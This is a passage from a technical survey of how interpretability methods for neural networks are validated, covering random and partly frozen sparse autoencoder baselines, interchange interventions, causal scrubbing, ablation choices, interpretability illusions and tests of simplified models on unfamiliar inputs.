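The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE could still find them. In small experiments, random networks with ReLU units produced fairly sparse outputs even from Gaussian noise, so they may also create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

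The result may be partly specific to language. Heap and colleagues mention work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that rare items in text, such as unusual words, often carry their own meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. They claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs find something extra in trained language models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

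### SAEs with frozen weights

Korznikov and colleagues, whose SAEs for synthetic data explained most of the variance while missing most of the features, kept the original model and randomised part of the SAE. Every SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions alongside an ordinary SAE:

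- The frozen decoder keeps its random decoder vectors, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder may change its vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. They repeated the experiments on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features.

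They compared the SAEs on four metrics. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs its input. The interpretability test again used a language model's descriptions of features, this time to sort 100 passages per feature by whether they activated it. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that feature alone classifies them. Causal editing copies feature values from one subject to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

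The best baseline scored 0.79 for reconstruction against 0.85 for the trained SAE, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a match. However, the four baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline, as their detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma's layer 12 make clear:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
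|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The interpretability score of 0.87 is for the soft-frozen decoder. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on a test where random guessing scores 0.5.

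It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained SAE. Over both models and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so there may be real differences in the remaining cases too. Still, the baselines achieved much of what the trained SAE did. In the probing test, guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder scored 0.692 and the trained SAE scored 0.721, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A probing score of 0.69 alone is no reason to conclude that an SAE has learned its decoder directions.

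The editing results for Llama are weak evidence about whether trained SAEs outperform the baselines, because the scores are close to what a method would get by changing nothing. Such a method would always fail on the target fact and always succeed on the others, for an average of 0.5. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.533 and the best baseline 0.519. One of the frozen SAEs scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing in the probing test. The scores at Gemma's layer 19 are just as close to 0.5. Gemma's layer 12 is the only one of the three layers where a trained SAE scored clearly above 0.5, and the fully frozen decoder did much worse than the trained SAE there.

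### What a half-frozen SAE can still learn

The rest of the SAE still trains in a frozen baseline, so the baseline is not a pure null. Interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when features are active, which the encoder alone determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder could therefore score well on both metrics by learning an encoder that detects real concepts. Its scores show that neither metric tests the decoder's directions, but they don't show that the features' activity is meaningless.

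For these two metrics, the frozen encoder is the stricter baseline, and it did worse on both. Even a random encoder has some information, because it reads activations from a trained model. If Gemma represents two inputs similarly, they will tend to activate the same random features. Korznikov and colleagues add that, with tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Sparse probing then selects those features.

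The soft-frozen decoder needs a closer look, since it supplied the best editing score. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it could hardly represent real features. For $m$ random starting vectors in $n$ dimensions, the probability that a given feature direction has a similarity of at least $\tau$ to any of them is at most

$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2}$$

With $m = 73{,}728$, $n = 2{,}304$ and $\tau = 0.8$, this is less than $10^{-315}$, so it is very unlikely that any decoder vector reaches a feature chosen in advance.

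But a vector can move a long way towards a feature without reaching it. Let $r$ be the starting vector and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1. It satisfies the constraint, and its similarity to $f$ is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully trained SAE for the sparse transformer in the previous section averaged only 0.465 with that model's true output vectors. The constraint therefore leaves room for a good deal of learning.

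Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint. The table includes the greatest similarity a decoder vector could reach with a feature orthogonal to the vector's starting value.

| Required similarity to the starting vector | Greatest similarity to such a feature | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
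| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

They emphasise how little the editing score fell between 0.80 and 0.95, while explained variance fell more. The last row suggests another reading, that the small learned part of each vector may account for much of the editing score. The score rose from 0.562 to 0.681 when the vectors could move even slightly.

A defender of SAEs could also argue that features carry meaning in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer individual features, so a dictionary whose features were meaningful only in groups would undermine the method's main uses. They also probed with groups of five features and consider the trained SAE's lead modest. On Gemma's layer 12, however, the BatchTopK SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.029 with one feature to 0.052 with five.

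Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend reading the gap for each metric separately. Their results support that narrower conclusion. They did not run the baselines on transcoders and don't claim the gaps would be the same for them.

### Measures that separate trained from untrained

Some measures do fall when there is nothing to find. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, because people have already labelled large sets of images. For each label, such as "striped breast" on a bird, they looked for a feature that is active on the images with that label and silent on the rest. They scored the fit by

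$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's active images that have the label, and $R$ is the share of labelled images on which it is active. One concept may be split over several features, so they also allowed groups of up to three, with each new feature chosen to cover images that the others had missed.

A feature can match a label by accident, for example by responding to tennis courts instead of balls. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make about 5,500 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast. Their perturbation score is

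$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the features matched to the added attribute, with each feature counted as on or off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. The score is positive when features for the added attribute switch on and features for the removed attribute switch off.

The matching scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and the perturbation score dropped to nearly zero. The score for whether each feature responds to similar images hardly changed. Another measure, of whether images that are close together in the original model's representation stay close together in the SAE's, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This is probably because random projections tend to preserve distances, while training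 for sparsity can distort them.

The matching score still needs a baseline. An untrained SAE's score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score before they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

A measure can pass this check and still be misleading. In TopK SAEs for CLIP's representations of birds, the corrected matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. A researcher who chose the dictionary by its matching score would get features that fit the labels well but respond poorly when the attribute itself changes. The untrained SAE is also an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' half-trained SAEs, so it is unclear whether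 either score would distinguish a trained SAE from a soft-frozen one. Both scores also cover only labelled concepts.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) needed no labels in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* because they looked at the connections between features. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, each with 32 active features per token, so the Jacobian has up to $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ nonzero entries per token. Each entry measures how a small change in one input feature affects one output feature. If most entries are close to zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features. To encourage this, they added the mean absolute value of these entries, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss.

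In a comparison between a trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model and a randomly re-initialised copy, the trained model's Jacobian had a smaller share of large entries, even with ordinary SAEs. The extra training term also reduced that share much more in the trained model than in the random one. Interpretability scores were about the same for Jacobian SAEs as for ordinary ones. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the Jacobian depends on what the MLP does to the features, whereas an interpretability score depends only on when each feature is active.

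Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They counted Jacobian entries above fixed thresholds, so the result depends partly on the Jacobian's overall scale, which can differ between trained and random networks. A sparse circuit can also be wrong, as the CLT's circuit for the Boolean network was.

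## Tests that intervene inside the model

An account of how a model works also implies what the model would do if one of its internal values were different. If a unit carries the answer to an intermediate question, changing the unit's value should change the output as though that answer had changed. Researchers test this by intervening on the model, which means they set the value by hand, run the rest of the model, and compare the output with the account's prediction. Mechanisms that give the same output on every ordinary input can give different outputs under an intervention, as the two Boolean networks did when their intermediate units were set to zero.

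### Interchange interventions

An intervention needs a value to insert, and an arbitrary number may mean nothing to the later layers. An interchange intervention, the swap behind InterpBench's training, takes the value from a different input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ AND $x_2$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden units,

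$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero, which is correct on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for $x_1$ and $h_2$ stands for $x_2$. One test of it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, here (0, 1). The units take the values $h_1 = 0.05$ and $h_2 = 0.5$.
2. Run it on a source input, here (1, 0), and record $h_1 = 0.45$.
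3. Run the base input again, but with $h_1$ set to 0.45.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. Under the hypothesis, the network now has "true" for $x_1$ from the source and "true" for $x_2$ from the base, so it should answer "true". But $0.45 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.05$, so it answers "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the prediction is right. If $A$ is the hypothesised algorithm with a variable $V$, and $N$ is the network with the matching unit $h$, then

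$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s\,\in\,X}\mathbf{1}\big[A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b)\big]$$

where $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source and $X$ is the set of inputs. When $b$ and $s$ are the same, the swap changes nothing and the comparison is the ordinary one between outputs. With 16 pairs for each unit, the network fails on six of 32, so its IIA is 81.25% although it agrees perfectly with AND on ordinary inputs.

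It fails because each unit also carries a little of the other input. On (1, 1), the sum passes the threshold only with both of these small contributions. Without one of them it is exactly 1, and without both it is 0.95. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network to match the algorithm after such a swap. A single update raised the IIA to 100% and didn't change the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

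In larger networks, researchers sample pairs of inputs because there are too many to run. They also rarely find a variable confined to one unit. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates and rotates back:

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

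Here $R$ is the rotation, and $P$ keeps only the coordinates to be swapped. Distributed alignment search trains $R$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

IIA is still a single number, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. IIA is a harder test than top-1 agreement because the algorithm must also predict the effects of swaps, but it compares only final outputs. As *PLOT* (2026) formulates it, the hypothesis specifies where to intervene but not how to translate an activation into a value of the algorithm's variable, so a high IIA doesn't show directly that the network's intermediate values match the algorithm's.

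### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a model by swapping in values that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For each unit, the researcher randomly picks another input that is equivalent for that unit under the hypothesis, and inserts the unit's value on that input. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from any input. The score is how much of the model's performance remains.

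Under the hypothesis for the AND network, $h_1$ depends only on $x_1$. On the input (1, 1), the researcher may therefore replace $h_1$ with its value on any input where $x_1$ is true, which is 0.5 or 0.45. Similarly, $h_2$ becomes 0.55 or 0.5. Only one of the four combinations exceeds the threshold, so the network gets (1, 1) right a quarter of the time, while still getting the other three inputs right. If all inputs are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 81.25%, the same as the IIA, because both tests combine the same pairs of values.

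A vague hypothesis can pass this test too easily. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters to every unit, there are no equivalent inputs to swap, so the model's performance doesn't change even though the hypothesis explains nothing. Researchers therefore need to report a causal scrubbing score together with how much the hypothesis allowed them to scramble.

### Checking every step of an interpretation

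Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that causal abstraction (the framework behind interchange interventions) and causal scrubbing tend to omit any direct check of the intermediate states. They treat an interpretation as a readable program with one step $f_i$ for each part of the model. Two translations connect the program to the model: $\alpha_i$ turns activations into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. An interpretation is valid with error $\varepsilon$ if four conditions hold at every step:

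| Check | What must hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(a_i) = z_i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(a_i) = f_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $T_{>i}(\gamma_i(z_i)) = T(x)$ |
| Component replaceability | $T_{>i}(\gamma_i(f_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1})))) = T(x)$ |

In these formulas, $a_i$ is the model's activation after part $i$, $z_i$ is what the program has computed from the input by that point, $T(x)$ is the model's output, and $T_{>i}$ is the rest of the model after part $i$. The equivalence checks compare internal states, while the replaceability checks insert the program's result into the model and test whether the output changes.

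The component checks give each step the model's own previous state, while the prefix checks run the program from the start, so its errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong 5% of the time, the whole program could be wrong up to half the time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the checks to a two-layer transformer they trained on 2-SAT problems. Solving a 2-SAT problem means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to some variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$". Each problem had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of test problems.

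According to their interpretation, the first layer groups the tokens into conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond when particular assignments, out of 32 possible, satisfy the formula. The model then answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They compared two readings of the neurons. The simple reading gives each neuron a list of assignments, any one of which activates it. The other gives each neuron a decision tree, in which some assignments can also suppress it.

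| Error rate (upper limit of a 95% confidence interval) | Simple reading | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state of the 34 neurons differs from the model's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output of the whole program differs from the model's | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple reading matches the model's outputs more often, but it is also wrong about the neurons much more often. Both results are possible because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so a reading can be wrong about the other 33 and still give the same output. The neuron check is also strict, since a mistake about any one of the 34 counts as an error.

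The scores also depend on the translations. When Palumbo and colleagues inserted the predicted neuron states into the model, they gave each active neuron a value of 2, well above the 0.5 at which they counted it as active. With this exaggeration, the decision trees changed the model's output on 1.28% of problems, compared with about 25% without it. For the first layer, the interpretation matched the model's state on every test problem, but only if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" counted as the same condition. When they counted as different, the error rate was 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the order has little effect on the second layer.

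A well-known interpretation of a model that adds numbers modulo 113 showed the same sensitivity. The model's intermediate values are continuous, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two of them count as equal. They found a perfect match for the second step when they counted values with the same later effects as equal. The step failed on every input when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place. Anyone who reports that an interpretation passes these checks therefore also needs to report the translations and the rule for equality.

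### Perturbing the features in an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a set of hypotheses about the original model. To test a hypothesis, they change a feature's activity, calculate how this would change the CLT's contribution to the MLP outputs, and apply that change to the MLP outputs in the original model.

A CLT feature writes to many layers. Adding its contribution at every layer might count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause the change at layer 3. The researchers therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, hold them fixed, and let the effects propagate only after that range. They also keep the attention patterns from the unaltered run, so the test can't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

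On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact digits. Their broader prediction held, since suppressing the last-digit features left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly intact.

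They also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on the other features. The graphs' influence scores and the measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This statistic compares rankings and is 1 when two lists have the same order. The graphs were therefore fairly good at showing which effects would be large, but the correlation doesn't measure whether they predicted the actual size of those effects.

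Some of this success was almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, the direct effect of feature A on feature B follows from fixed weights. If the graph shows a chain from A to B to C to an output token, only A's effects on C and the token really test the graph. Including directly connected pairs may therefore have raised the correlation.

In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the changes layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. After several layers, their directions differed more and their sizes differed drastically. A likely reason for the difference in size is normalisation, which divides a layer's input by its overall size. The original model recalculates this divisor after a perturbation,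 while the local replacement model keeps the old one.

The direction of the changes also matched slightly less well for larger CLTs, although these reconstructed the activations better. A researcher who chose a CLT by its reconstruction error might therefore get one that predicts interventions a little worse. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities comparable to those of CLTs.

These results look worse than those of the case studies, partly because the case studies used weaker tests. There, the researchers usually perturbed whole groups of related features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

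Interventions can also show that a strong connection doesn't matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrote a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection only ever made predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

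### Hybrids of the original and the replacement

An intervention can also replace the entire state between two layers, as in the hybrids that Hu and colleagues built from a reasoning model and its replacement. Let $h_\ell$ be the reasoning model's state after layer $\ell$ and $M^\ell$ its layers, with hats for the replacement model, and let $y$ be the reasoning model's output probabilities. The training terms that reward good hybrids, called bridging losses, are

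$$\mathcal{L}^{r\to t} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(y,\ (M^L\circ\cdots\circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat h_\ell)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^{t\to r} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(y,\ (\hat M^L\circ\cdots\circ \hat M^{\ell+1})(h_\ell)\big)$$

In the first formula, the replacement model starts and the reasoning model finishes, and in the second the order is reversed.

Hybrids can expose errors that cancel out in the full replacement. Suppose the replacement's layer 5 makes a mistake that its layer 6 corrects. The full replacement would give the right output, but a hybrid that switches to the original model after layer 5 would not, because the original's layer 6 doesn't correct that mistake.

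After training, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer, and measured each hybrid's KL divergence from the reasoning model's output. Every hybrid was closer to the reasoning model than the full replacement was, and the divergence fell steadily as they kept more of the original layers. They take this as a sign that each replacement layer approximates the matching original layer, rather than making errors that later layers correct.

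The single-layer hybrids are the most independent evidence for this, because training directly rewarded the other two kinds. A model with 28 layers has $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible hybrids, and the bridging losses cover only those that switch once.

Tests with hybrids can also miss errors. The lookup that ignored the Boolean network's intermediate units would pass in every hybrid, because it would still receive only normal states.

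### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads, whole MLPs, neurons or sparse features |
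| Kind of part | Nodes, edges or whole branches |
| Value inserted | Zero, the mean, noise or the value from another input |
| Token positions | All of them or specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run or repair a damaged one |
| What to change | The circuit or everything outside it |

The paper compares published methods that all differ from one another in at least one of these choices, so their scores aren't directly comparable. According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary of the paper, even seemingly insignificant changes in method can strongly affect the score.

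The share of a model's behaviour that a circuit recovers can depend on what replaces the parts left out of it. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is the sum of two parts, A and B, and the proposed circuit contains only A. On the input of interest, A contributes 1 and B contributes 3. B's average over all inputs is 2, and its value on the contrasting input is 1. Setting B to zero leaves 1 of the original 4 points, so the circuit recovers 25% of the behaviour. Setting B to its average leaves 3 points, or 75%, and setting it to its value on the contrasting input leaves 2 points, or 50%.

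All these percentages are correct, because each ablation measures something different. Zeroing B tests what A can do without any contribution from B. Setting B to its mean tests whether A can produce the answer when B contributes its usual amount but carries no information about this input. Researchers can avoid misleading comparisons by choosing the question and all six settings before the test, and by comparing only circuits they tested in the same way. If they claim that a result holds for any ablation, they should show that it holds for several.

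### Directions that activate dormant pathways

A search for the best direction to swap can find one that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction combines one part that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output and another that affects the output but is normally inactive.

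For example, a network with three hidden units might turn a number $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit because the first is not used in the output and the second is always zero.

Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps only the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies entirely in the first two units. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the source's. This apparently complete success came from taking information from a unit that the output ignores and writing it into a unit that is otherwise never active.

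In this network, replacing the first two units entirely changes the state to (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so these units don't normally carry $x$ to the output. If a swap along one direction has a much larger effect than replacing the whole component, that is therefore a warning sign.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including developers of distributed alignment search, argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so a test for illusions can reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

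Comparing a direction with its whole component can also give a false alarm. If one unit adds $x$ to the output and another subtracts it, replacing both has no effect, even though the model uses each. Before rejecting a direction because of this comparison, a researcher should therefore check which units it combines and whether they are active on ordinary inputs.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

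Rotation is only one way to match a network's activations with an algorithm's variables, since the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping is unrestricted, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the later layers can produce every output from some hidden state.

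These assumptions are enough because the mapping itself can compute the algorithm's variables. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether two objects are the same. If every input leads to a different hidden state, a flexible mapping can relabel the states so that one coordinate equals that variable, even if the network never compares the objects. After a swap, the inverse mapping can produce a hidden state from which the network gives the predicted answer.

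Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. Earlier work with rotations found that the first layer matched the tested algorithms more easily than later layers. With more flexible mappings, this difference disappeared, and even networks with random weights reached an IIA above 80%.

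With a flexible mapping, randomly initialised Pythia language models reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on sentences of the "Mary and John" type. So did the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. An IIA of 100% under such a mapping is therefore no evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions such as rotations removes this problem, but it assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly, and there is evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, but they found that models needed simpler mappings for a perfect match as training progressed. Researchers could therefore report IIA for mappings of increasing complexity and also test each one on a copy of the network with random weights. A simple mapping that works only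 on the trained network is much better evidence than a complex one that works on both.

Even a strict mapping may leave several explanations standing, as the exhaustive search of small XOR networks showed.

### States the model never meets

The AND network failed its test in a state that no input can produce. With inputs of 0 or 1, $h_1$ is 0.45 only on (1, 0), and $h_2$ is 0.5 only on (0, 1), so the two values never occur together. The failure shows that each unit carries some of the other input, but not that the network would make a mistake in use.

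Ameisen and colleagues create such states when they suppress features. A CLT feature's activity is never negative in normal operation, but they often set it to the negative of its original value because setting it to zero has too little effect. In the acronym example, one group of features had only a minor effect on the output even at the negative of its original value, but a clear effect at five times that negative value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention is needed to compensate. But a strong intervention may also trigger responses unrelated to how the model normally works. Keeping inserted values within the range that a feature takes on real text reduces this risk, although unusual combinations of values can still occur.

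In 2026, researchers at the company Guide Labs proposed training the model on the altered states. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

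Here $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's score for output $y$, and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the predicted change. The other condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered states. Without it, a measured effect may show only how the model reacts to unfamiliar states.

The model Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, so a researcher can mask a word to find out how much it mattered without giving the model a kind of input it didn't see in training. Just before the output, the model passes its state through a layer of labelled concepts. The score of each possible token is the exact sum of these concepts' contributions and an unlabelled remainder, so researchers know in advance how changing one concept's contribution will affect the scores. An intervention on a concept counts as valid if it stays within the range of values the concept normally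 takes or uses values sampled during training.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The guarantee covers only the specified interventions. It doesn't explain how the transformer below the concept layer determines which concepts are present, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it does. It also can't validate an explanation of a model already trained in the ordinary way, because training that model on altered states would change the mechanism under study.

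## Tests on inputs unlike the validation data

Interventions can put a model into states that no input would produce. Researchers can avoid this by changing the input instead. They run the original model and the replacement on inputs unlike the data they used to build and tune the replacement, and compare the outputs again.

### What agreement on familiar inputs guarantees

Researchers fit a replacement model to data from one source and choose settings, such as the dictionary size, by how well the model performs on that data. Fresh samples from the same source can show whether the replacement has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it makes errors on kinds of input that the source doesn't contain.

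Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee that makes this limit explicit. They collect the set $G$ of SAE features that are active on a calibration sample, and bound the original model's average loss $R(M)$ by

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $h_G$ is the model with the SAE inserted and restricted to the features in $G$, and $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss from using the SAE's reconstruction. The probability that a new input needs a feature outside $G$ is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss on one input. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the unknown terms from held-out samples, with a margin for sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. But the proof assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the inputs the guarantee covers. If $\eta$ is 1% for web text, it could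 still be 40% for legal contracts, and testing on more web text wouldn't reveal this. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also limit the guarantee to predictions, so it doesn't cover what the features mean.

An early experiment with two toy transformers shows how much similar models can differ on new inputs. A hobbyist trained them on 24-letter sequences, each a six-letter block repeated four times. One model had a single layer, modified so that it could also use the letter before each position, and the other had two layers. On random test sequences, the one-layer model had a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer model had a loss of 1.40.

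From the weights, the experimenter concluded that the one-layer model mainly copies the letter six places before the one it has to predict. The two-layer model seemed to avoid recent letters and copy from the earliest match. With a repeating block, both rules give the same letter. They differ on sequences that begin with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF:

| Next 12 letters | One-layer loss | Two-layer loss |
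|---|---|---|
| Second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| First block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Guessing uniformly among 26 letters gives a loss of 3.26, so the two-layer model put most of its probability on letters other than those in the second block. The one-layer model did fairly well on both continuations, so it can't be strictly following its supposed rule. The experimenter compared only losses, not individual predictions, so the models may have disagreed on some ordinary sequences too. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference between 0.73 and 6.42 from the test losses.

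### Simplified models of brackets and code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested replacement models systematically in this way. They simplified attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, and it attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications:

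- **Projection:** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions that capture the most of them. With these directions as the columns of $V_k$, the score $q\cdot k_j$ for position $j$ becomes $(V_k^{\top}q)\cdot(V_k^{\top}k_j)$.
- **Clustering:** They grouped the keys and queries from the same kind of sample into clusters, and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.
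- **One-hot attention:** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which requires no data.

Friedman and colleagues' first task used a Dyck language, which consists of strings of correctly matched brackets such as ([])[]. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket, and were scored only on those at least 10 places after their matching opening bracket. To predict the type correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The head in the second layer does this, so they simplified that head and ran the rest of the model as before.

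| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Agreement after projection or clustering | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of opening and closing seen in training, with different bracket types | 100% | High | High |
| Unseen patterns | Nearly 100% | Lower | High |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Lower | Lower |

On the seen patterns, a simplified model with keys and queries cut from 32 dimensions to four made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have expected the original to generalise much worse than it did.

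The error patterns suggest why. The strongest directions in the keys and queries record depth only roughly, and one of them mainly shows whether the depth is odd or even. A head that uses only these directions tends to attend to a bracket an even number of places from the right one. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The original may use additional directions for deep nesting that a projection fitted to shallower strings discards.

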